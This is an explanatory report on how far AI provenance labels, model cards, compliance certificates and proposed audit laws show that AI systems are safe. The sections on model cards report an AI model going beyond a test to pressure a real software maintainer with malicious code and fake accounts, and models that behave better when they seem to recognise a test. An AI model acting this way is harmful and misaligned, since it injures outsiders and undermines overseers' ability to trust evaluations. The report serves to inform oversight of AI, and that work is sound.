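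The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. The Act doesn't explicitly require it to be difficult to forge, so a watermark that anyone could copy onto a real photo might comply. The disclosure must also follow widely accepted industry standards, which could indirectly require C2PA's signatures, but these protect only the metadata.

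From 1 January 2027, large online platforms in California will have to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it where they can avoid doing so. This should prevent many of the accidental losses that make a missing label uninformative, though people will still be able to remove the data by taking a screenshot. A platform will have to show whether a picture has a digital signature, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to check whether the certificate has been revoked. The Act does refer to provenance data that "reliably indicates" a picture's origin, and a court might find that the data attached to Horshack's picture of a flying pug didn't meet that description.

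Cameras, phones and sound recorders first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 will have to embed a hidden disclosure in their recordings by default, as far as is feasible and existing standards allow. The disclosure must identify the maker, the device and the time. Nikon's Z6 III could have recorded all three accurately while signing a picture from another camera. If most new phones comply, viewers will have more reason to doubt a photo without a credential. A fault in one popular phone could also put valid signatures on false pictures from far more devices than Nikon's did.

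## Does a model card show that a model is safe?

The signature on an AI-generated picture shows which company's model made it, but not how that model behaves. People mostly rely on the model card for that. The developer writes the card, chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish.

### From two pages to 319

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) addressed a fairly specific problem. Commercial face recognition systems worked much worse for some groups than others, and people found out only after the systems were in use. An overall accuracy figure can hide this difference. Suppose a system is right about 98% of 9,000 light-skinned faces and 70% of 1,000 dark-skinned ones. Its overall accuracy is still 95.2%. A model card would give the results for each group, and for combinations such as older women.

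The card was meant to be one or two pages long. It would name the developer and the version, describe the test data, and list the intended uses and the uses to avoid, such as running a text classifier on very short passages. Mitchell and colleagues wrote sample cards for a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. They didn't expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods, and they acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

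A general model can write software, browse the web and answer questions about chemistry, so its developer has far more to test than the developer of a single-purpose smile detector. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, is 319 pages long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by someone who reads these documents regularly, reports skipping parts of it. Much of a modern card concerns whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It also covers alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as intended and stays within its set limits.

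### How complete are the cards?

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) found 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The cards covered only 42.8% of the models there, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers had left many sections of the cards blank. The paper also found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers a reason to write one whether or not it is candid.

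Large companies disclose more, but not consistently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 of them on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The companies usually published test results but said much less about their methods, and few gave outsiders enough detail to repeat the tests. They also said little about train-test overlap, which inflates a model's score because the model has already seen some of the test in training.

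The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates the decline, because the researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers had to compile the other six, so a company that didn't cooperate may have lost points for information that was hard to find. Commercial pressure seems to lead companies to disclose more. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what goes into a model, such as its training data.

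A transparency score also depends heavily on what the researchers count. xAI, which makes the Grok models, scored 14 on the Index, among the lowest scores in the Index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that xAI shared nothing about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce them. Yet Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, put xAI among the leaders, at about 80%. They used language models to find and score the documents for 50 models, and gave 45% of the marks to safety testing and critical risks. xAI may also have become more transparent, since the Index scored Grok 3 and the Atlas analysed documents for the later Grok 4.1.

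*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) manually checked the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no model card. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. The other companies may well have safeguards, but a buyer can't learn about them from these documents.

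Even a complete card can describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for collecting test results in a standard format, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing. A developer that gave a model five easy questions and documented them carefully could get a very high completeness score.

### Is it the same model?

In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and didn't release. Meta mentioned this in its launch material, though not prominently. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

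A model can also change when another company runs it. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and a company can save money by storing the model's numbers less precisely. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a way to detect such changes. Because a model's answers vary at random, they sent the same prompts many times to a reference copy and to the company's service, then used a statistical test to judge whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Of 31 services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's original models.

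A difference doesn't prove that a service is dishonest or that its answers are worse, because different settings could also cause it. The test also needs a reference copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on a model's answers have trouble detecting subtle substitutions, such as replacing the model for only some requests.

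Other developers also build new models from open-weight ones, or train them on another model's answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" that would name these earlier models, because the new one may inherit their biases and blind spots. The card would also record what safety training the new model had received, since that model may differ greatly from the one the original card describes.

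The developer itself may change what users get. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would quietly weaken answers to some requests for help in developing advanced AI models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users wouldn't have known which answers had been weakened, so they couldn't have trusted their own tests on such requests either. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" and reported that Anthropic backed down after an outcry from researchers. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that the company revised its description of these safeguards two days after publication. Such requests now go to a less capable Opus model.

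### Late and outdated cards

A model card can't help people who have to choose a model before the card is published. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published the model card about three weeks later.

Model cards can also become outdated within weeks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic said it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. That month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a test. When Anthropic published the card for the next version on 1 September, it described the alignment risk as "low". Anyone relying on a saved copy of the July card would have missed this small change and the reasons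 for it.

### When a model recognises a test

UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. AISI had given the model internet access and run it without Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, so the conditions differed from those in which most customers use it.

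In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for AISI. They created 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's newer models did far better, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

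On a system card, this would look like a large improvement. However, the newer Claude models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

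A model that can recognise tests can look safer on its model card than it is in real use. Suppose a model does something harmful in 20% of the cases it doesn't identify as tests, and never in those it does. If it correctly identifies 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real use for tests, its card will show a harm rate of 2%, but the rate in real use will be 19%.

Recognition probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.1 were as willing to attack as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect a test, it would have had to recognise more than 99% of the exercises to get its rate down to 0.3%. That is a high share, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Recognition could more easily explain some other results. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's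 own simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Under the same assumption, Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise just over 60% of those tests to produce that fall.

A single figure on a model card can also mislead. The same model got 0.3% in one test and 30% in another, and both figures can be correct because the tests used different scenarios and counted different actions. A developer that wanted to look good could publish only the 0.3% figure.

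Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody would be harmed. AISI has tried to make its tests more realistic, in one case by simulating a coding agent inside an AI company, but more capable models may recognize these simulations too.

Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable substitute for testing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues also recreated the original incident and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 generally said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run. With a further section headed "DO NOT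 ATTACK", it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. A model card based on question-and-answer tests could have made all six look safer than they were.

Anthropic has disclosed that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The model did this most in the situations that matter most, such as when it faced being shut down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists as a limit of its assessment that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. This warning is useful, but readers can't use it to work out how far to adjust the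 results.

### A card in exchange for immunity

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which US senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers a stronger reason to publish model cards. It would protect them from civil lawsuits over their products' errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model card before release, along with the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, and keep both up to date. They would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failures.

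*S. 2081* (2025), a US Senate bill, argues in its findings that nobody knows who is liable when AI makes a mistake, and that this discourages professionals from using helpful tools. Professionals already have a duty to understand the tools they use, but they can't if developers withhold the necessary information. Under the bill, the developer would supply that information and the professional would be responsible for using it properly.

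But a patient could lose the right to sue a developer because the developer published a document that nobody checked. The bill requires developers to describe their products "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers", which is a low standard if those peers publish very little. In the signalling condition, immunity would greatly increase *V*, the card's value to its holder, without much raising the cost of writing a misleading one. Developers might also list every conceivable failure to protect themselves, and few doctors have time to read a 319-page card.

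The bill has some safeguards. Developers would still be liable for recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud and knowing misrepresentation, so they couldn't safely publish a card they knew to be false. They could redact trade secrets only if these were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction. They would also have 30 days to update the card after releasing a new version or discovering a serious flaw. But missing the deadline would end their immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update. The injured person would have to prove that connection, probably using documents the developer holds. Making immunity depend on an outside audit would deal with more of the problem.

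The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and was still there on 1 December 2025, the date it was supposed to take effect. Unless it passes first, it will lapse when the current two-year Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Claims specific enough to check

Despite these faults, a model card can commit a developer to specific claims. If a company says that a particular version of its model refuses 94% of the prompts in a particular collection, others can try to repeat the result, and customers and regulators can hold the company to it. Critics have little to test if the company says only that the model is safe. Cards also let people object to what a developer discloses. Researchers could protest against Fable 5's hidden interference because Anthropic had announced it, and the changelog publicly records the correction.

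This works only if the card includes enough detail. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need. To check the 94% figure, for instance, they would need the prompts, the exact version of the model, and the rules for deciding what counts as a refusal. Developers often withhold the prompts and the instructions given to raters. The claims with the most serious consequences are often the hardest to check. When developers claim that testers found no dangerous help with weapons, they almost never publish the test procedure or explain how they decided what level of help would be dangerous.

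Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret, since a test of whether a model can help build biological weapons could itself help someone build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers examine such material in confidence. If that is too risky, a developer could mention the result but couldn't use it as evidence that the model is safe enough to release. Their proposal covers papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not a company's own system card, but a reader can apply the same rule to any card.

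### Reading one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good example. It has more than 200 pages and covers two versions of one model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to approved organisations. The table shows how far an outsider could test the card's main kinds of claim.

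| Claim | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|
| The model is better at coding and office work | Yes. Any customer can try it on their own tasks or a public benchmark. |
| Fable's safeguards block certain dangerous requests | Partly. A customer can count refusals, but can't show that nobody will find a way around them. |
| Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model | Hardly. Someone with access to both could compare their answers to ordinary questions, but similar answers wouldn't prove it. |
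| How far the model could help with a cyberattack | Only with special access. AISI ran its tests with the cybersecurity safeguards off. |
| How far the model could help with a biological weapon | Generally not. The necessary tests are too dangerous to publish. |
| METR, an independent research group, tested the model | Yes, by asking METR. Its findings still depend on the access Anthropic gave it. |
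| Alignment risk is low | Not as a whole. Outsiders can test particular behaviours, but the model may recognise the tests. |

The developer also decides who gets access before release. eWeek reported that Anthropic kept a later Claude model, apparently Mythos 5.2, out of UK pre-release testing. The company had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after the July incident. "Low" is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify a rate of harmful behaviour. If Anthropic had predicted harmful actions in fewer than 1% of a defined set of tasks, AISI could have tested that prediction.

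Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with models that respond up to 30% faster, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Any customer can check this by timing the responses. The travel company from earlier might care more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in an email or web page. The new system card has a section on this, according to the table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company can check the result itself by putting harmless instructions, such as a request to add a certain word to the reply, in a few hundred test emails and counting how often its own agent follows them.

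## What does a safety certificate certify, and who pays for it?

Many companies never test an AI system before they buy it, even when a test would take only a few hundred emails. They ask the seller for a certificate instead. A certificate ought to be more reliable than the developer's own model card because an outside body grants it. But the seller usually pays that body, and the body may have examined things that have little to do with how the model behaves.

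### What the auditor examined

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells an AI agent that answers email for travel companies. In its own tests, instructions hidden in an email took control of the agent 12% of the time.

Larkfield could get its management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI work, assess the risks, decide what to do about them and regularly review whether the arrangements are working. An auditor might find that staff had recorded the 12% figure, that a manager had accepted the risk, and that the company planned to review it in six months. That could be enough to pass, because the standard sets no limit on how often a model may go wrong.

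Larkfield could also get a SOC 2 report on its security controls, such as two-step login or closing the accounts of people who leave. Strictly, this is an attestation, meaning an accountant's signed opinion, though companies often call it a certificate. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the rules. TechInformed explains that the report can cover controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months. Larkfield's report could accurately state that only authorised employees can read customers' mail, even though a stranger can get the agent to forward it.

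The EU's AI Act comes closer to certifying a product. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking, which is also used on toys and kettles. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, no outsider takes part in the assessment. An independent "notified body" is involved with some biometric systems, and with AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties probably wouldn't apply to Larkfield's email agent.

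A travel company mainly wants to know how often the agent will do something harmful. To find out, somebody has to run the agent and count the harmful actions, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. A certificate based on that work would have to state the version, the tests and the rate, and it would be out of date once Larkfield changed the model.

Larkfield's website can nevertheless show its ISO certificate and its SOC 2 report under the heading "Independently certified safe AI". Both documents are genuine. If attackers sent one customer 50 emails a month with hidden instructions, about six would succeed, and both documents would still be valid. A buyer can find out what they cover by asking for the scope statement on the ISO certificate and for the full SOC 2 report, which lists the controls the auditor tested and any that failed.

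### The allegations against Delve

A full report helps only if the auditor did the tests. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. It promised to use AI to cut the work from months to days, and by its own count it had more than 1,700 customers by March 2026.

In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, that the links led to drafts and that customers' reports were still valid. The following March, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of the customers published an analysis of the leaked files (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The author alleged that Delve wrote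 the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without proper checks.

DeepDelver found the same nonsensical sentence about cloud infrastructure in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files, and the same grammatical mistake in 492. Some drafts already contained the test results and the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a signature or a description of its business. All 259 Type II reports stated that four controls couldn't be tested because the events that would trigger them, including security incidents and significant changes to people's roles, hadn't happened during the audit period. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report.

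Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that overlap is normal because companies adopt standard sets of controls and auditors supply the templates. That reasonably explains matching descriptions of security measures, but it explains matching test results less well. Suppose each company had a 95% chance of going the whole period without a significant change in anyone's role, which is generous for start-ups. The chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 590,000. The sentence reporting no such change was almost certainly boilerplate, at least in the drafts.

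The dispute is therefore about what happened to the drafts afterwards. Delve says it gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. If so, the leaked files show a bad template but don't show that any audit was false. DeepDelver alleges that auditors approved the drafts with little or no change. The signed reports and the auditors' own test records could settle the matter. Even an honest auditor would be better off without a draft that already contains a favourable verdict, since keeping the verdict takes less work than replacing it.

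DeepDelver is an interested party, and admits in the post that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a potential customer false answers about security. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik says that an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences, stole internal data and used it for a smear campaign. But how someone obtained the files doesn't affect whether they are authentic, and Kaushik had already confirmed that the spreadsheet linked to draft reports.

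Kaushik also apologised to customers and conceded that Delve had fallen short of its own standards as it grew, but he didn't concede that anyone had faked an audit. He offered free new audits, said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, and halted any automation that interacted with auditors' work.

Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, has since parted ways with it, according to a post by Delve's chief operating officer quoted in TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. The AICPA issued a notice about allegations involving a compliance vendor and promised to act against members if auditors had broken professional standards or worked without a licence, according to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. One lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI, names Delve among the defendants, ShowBiz & Sports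 Lifestyle reported. None of these is a finding against Delve, because an investor can leave for many reasons, the AICPA's warning was conditional, and a complaint contains only what the plaintiff alleges.

The customers of Delve's customers are the least able to judge the reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing. The AICPA's main protection against this is peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's firms, but according to Lema, a new firm can sell audits for some time before its first review. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for these reviewers as firms take on more SOC 2 work.

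### LiteLLM's breach

LiteLLM is a program that gives developers a single connection to more than 100 AI models. Its website advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and certification under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. LiteLLM had hired Delve twice to help obtain them, according to Digital Today. On 24 March 2026, within days of DeepDelver's post, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and access keys from users' computers. They were available for about 40 minutes. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek certification again with Vanta, a rival of Delve, and choose its own independent auditor.

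There is no evidence that Delve's work caused the breach, despite the timing. LiteLLM traced the breach to Trivy, another company's security scanner, which attackers had compromised a few days earlier. LiteLLM's release system didn't require a specific version of Trivy. It also stored long-lived release passwords among its settings, which widened the damage.

A careful auditor might have questioned both practices. But a SOC 2 auditor tests the controls a company says it has, and those may not cover the version of its scanner. LiteLLM could have received a clean report from a strict auditor and still suffered the same attack.

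Delve let customers use their own auditor or one from its network. An auditor from the network depends on Delve for future work, so it has a reason not to find fault with the evidence Delve prepared. LiteLLM's decision to pick its own auditor addresses this conflict of interest.

### Who hires the auditor

Even an auditor that a company finds for itself has a conflict of interest. The company pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, while the auditor doesn't know most of the people who rely on the certificate.

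Suppose an auditor earns $20,000 a year from a client whose controls are inadequate. Failing the client means losing the fee. Passing it carries a 1% chance that someone finds out, which would cost the auditor $500,000 in lost business and legal bills. The expected loss is $5,000, so passing the client leaves the auditor $15,000 better off on average. Failing it would make financial sense only if the chance of exposure were above 4%. This is the signalling condition applied to the issuer instead of the holder. Professional pride keeps many auditors honest anyway, but they have to compete on price with dishonest ones.

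Buyers who want a badge more than an examination make this worse. DeepDelver describes bargaining Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 for help with SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The price also included a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the whole fee had gone to the specialists, they would have earned only $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, the test never took place, and Delve said an automated scan would do.

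The best-known European precedent concerns breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed certification to sell in the EU, and it paid a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, to audit its quality system. PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone and easily hid the evidence from auditors because they announced their visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after several hundred thousand women had received PIP implants.

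TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, though it had to act on signs of trouble. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The case shows that a fraudulent manufacturer had little to fear from an audit based mostly on paperwork, though it doesn't establish that the fee made the auditors lenient. An auditor who read Larkfield's risk records without running its agent would be in much the same position. After the PIP fraud, the EU began requiring surprise inspections of medical device makers at least once every five years.

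Other remedies change how auditors are paid. A law can ban fees that depend on the audit's result. It can also have someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor, which made auditors more honest in a field experiment with Indian factories. California has chosen the weaker remedy, the ban on such fees. A new law in Illinois and a federal draft bill also leave developers to hire their own auditors.

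### California's SB 813

Several American plans for auditing AI involve independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. California's SB 813, which the group Fathom sponsored, went through three quite different designs.

In 2025 the bill offered legal protection to developers who obtained a certificate. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects summaries of successive versions, if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury describes an early version in which certification was an affirmative defence, except against claims of intentional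 misconduct.

An injured person normally has to prove that the developer was careless. A presumption makes this harder, because the court starts by assuming that the developer was careful. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the injured person proves everything else. Either way, a certificate from a body that the developer had chosen and paid could have weakened a family's lawsuit over a harmful chatbot.

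By mid-2026 the presumption was gone, and the bill proposed a seven-member state commission instead. *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) explains that the commission would have set two levels of standard. The minimum level would have covered compliance with state law. The advanced level would have been for systems that went well beyond the minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety, so it could have led to certificates about a model's measured risk. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The Assembly committee suggested that working groups of specialists draft the standards.

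The final law has working groups but no commission or levels. The legislature passed it on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that he also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

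The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise and are free of their clients' control. An IVO may charge a client market rates but can't make its fee depend on what it finds. This rules out bonuses for favourable results, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client.

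The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs, taking into account factors such as false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. The text has no rule for audits that an IVO completed before its suspension, so a developer might keep advertising those audits.

The legal protection that remains is much weaker. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A jury can give it some weight or none. An audit could even help the injured person, for example by showing that the developer knew about a fault and didn't fix it. But a developer may still try to impress a jury by saying the system was audited, so much will depend on whether the other side gets to examine what the auditor did.

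The final version of SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. It defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, which is closer to a SOC 2 report than to a test of the model. The state will approve IVOs partly for their skill at assessing the risks of AI systems in operation, but the law doesn't require anyone to use that skill.

### Audits that developers can't decline

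Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that would require audits twice a year. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licences.

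The table compares the main safeguards. The columns for Illinois and the federal draft follow the Assembly committee's summary.

| | California SB 813 | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | Yes, every year | Yes, twice a year |
| What does it cover? | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Compliance, and whether the developer's plan for managing risk is adequate |
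| How does it handle conflicts of interest? | No fee may depend on the result, and the client can't control the auditor | The report must list conflicts and explain how the auditor manages them | The federal centre sets the rules |
| What can the auditor see? | Whatever the client agrees to | Everything reasonably necessary | Unredacted documents, staff and records |
| Who sees the results? | No duty to publish | State officials can read the report, and the developer publishes a summary | The federal centre, which publishes overall findings |

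An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has done what the law and its own plan require. A developer with an undemanding plan could therefore pass easily, as Larkfield could under ISO/IEC 42001. The federal draft addresses this by having the auditor judge the plan itself. Illinois also asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditors have not had the decades that accountants had to agree on them. The lead auditor must sign the report and name everyone who worked on it, so a careless audit could at least be traced to the people responsible.

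Other states are taking smaller steps. Virginia has passed a law to study the idea, Connecticut has a pilot programme, and Ohio lawmakers have proposed their own IVOs. TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, warned the Assembly committee that developers could face several incompatible sets of "best practices". That is a real problem, though it is partly an argument for the federal draft.

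### Experts who compete for clients

Supporters of private verifiers argue that governments can't hire enough specialists and can't rewrite laws as fast as AI changes. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backed SB 813, told the committee that technical rules in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. Experts outside government could update their methods without waiting for a vote. The mid-2026 version of the bill would also have let developers earn recognition for exceeding the minimum, giving careful companies something to gain.

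AI auditing expertise is still scarce, however. Trade groups including TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They have an interest in delaying audits, but they have a point. Several earlier California bills would have required audits, but by July 2026 none had become law with that requirement intact. The state has now set up a register and qualifications first, which is a sensible response if audit requirements follow. If they don't, California will have a list of approved auditors whom few developers have reason to hire.

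Competition between verifiers may also make them less strict. Suppose each of three verifiers would catch a particular dangerous fault 80% of the time. A developer whose system has the fault would have a 20% chance of passing with one verifier. If the developer could try all three and show customers only the best result, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the verifiers make mistakes independently. No verifier has done anything wrong in this example, and the chance would be higher still if one lowered its standards to win business.

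A regulator can prevent this by seeing every result, including failures. The federal draft has IVOs send their results to the licensing centre, which could notice a developer that kept changing auditors. SB 813 requires each IVO to report annually on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but not on how many clients it failed, so a verifier that passed every client could comply.

Legal protection would give developers more reason to look for the most lenient verifier. Supporters of the 2025 text could reply that few companies will volunteer for an expensive examination without a reward. This is the strongest argument for legal protection, and it applies to the California law as it stands. But legal protection isn't the only way to get large developers examined, since Illinois does so without weakening anyone's right to sue.

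Anthropic's proposal, which the Assembly committee also describes, comes closest to making auditors financially independent of the developers they audit. In June 2026, the company called for a law requiring outside evaluators to assess a model's risks themselves and publish any disagreement with the developer's assessment. It suggested that governments or a shared fund could pay the evaluators. An evaluator paid this way could contradict Anthropic without losing its income, provided Anthropic had no say in who got the money.

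## What should a credential for an AI agent say?

When a program uses a customer's account to buy a train ticket, the railway needs to know who runs the program, whom it is acting for and what that person has permitted. Most website operators have no good way to find out, and an audit of a company's controls doesn't show whether the program is allowed to buy the ticket. In October 2026 Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced an open standard called the Personal Agent Protocol. According to its website, companies must currently either block an agent or let it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer could.

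### An ID for each agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID combines an identifier, which is a string unique to that instance, with attributes such as the company running it, its system card or its past incidents. An aircraft's tail number similarly lets an investigator look up the maintenance history of one particular Boeing 747.

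Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for instance if an attacker has hijacked one of them. A hash of the model's files would be the same for both. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such a hash a partial identifier, because every agent running the same release shares it.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a swindler whose agent creates several others to make scam phone calls. Each new agent has an ID that links back to the first agent. The phone company stores the ID with the record of each call, so the police can follow the links to the swindler. They could probably find the swindler without IDs by tracing internet addresses, but it would take longer.

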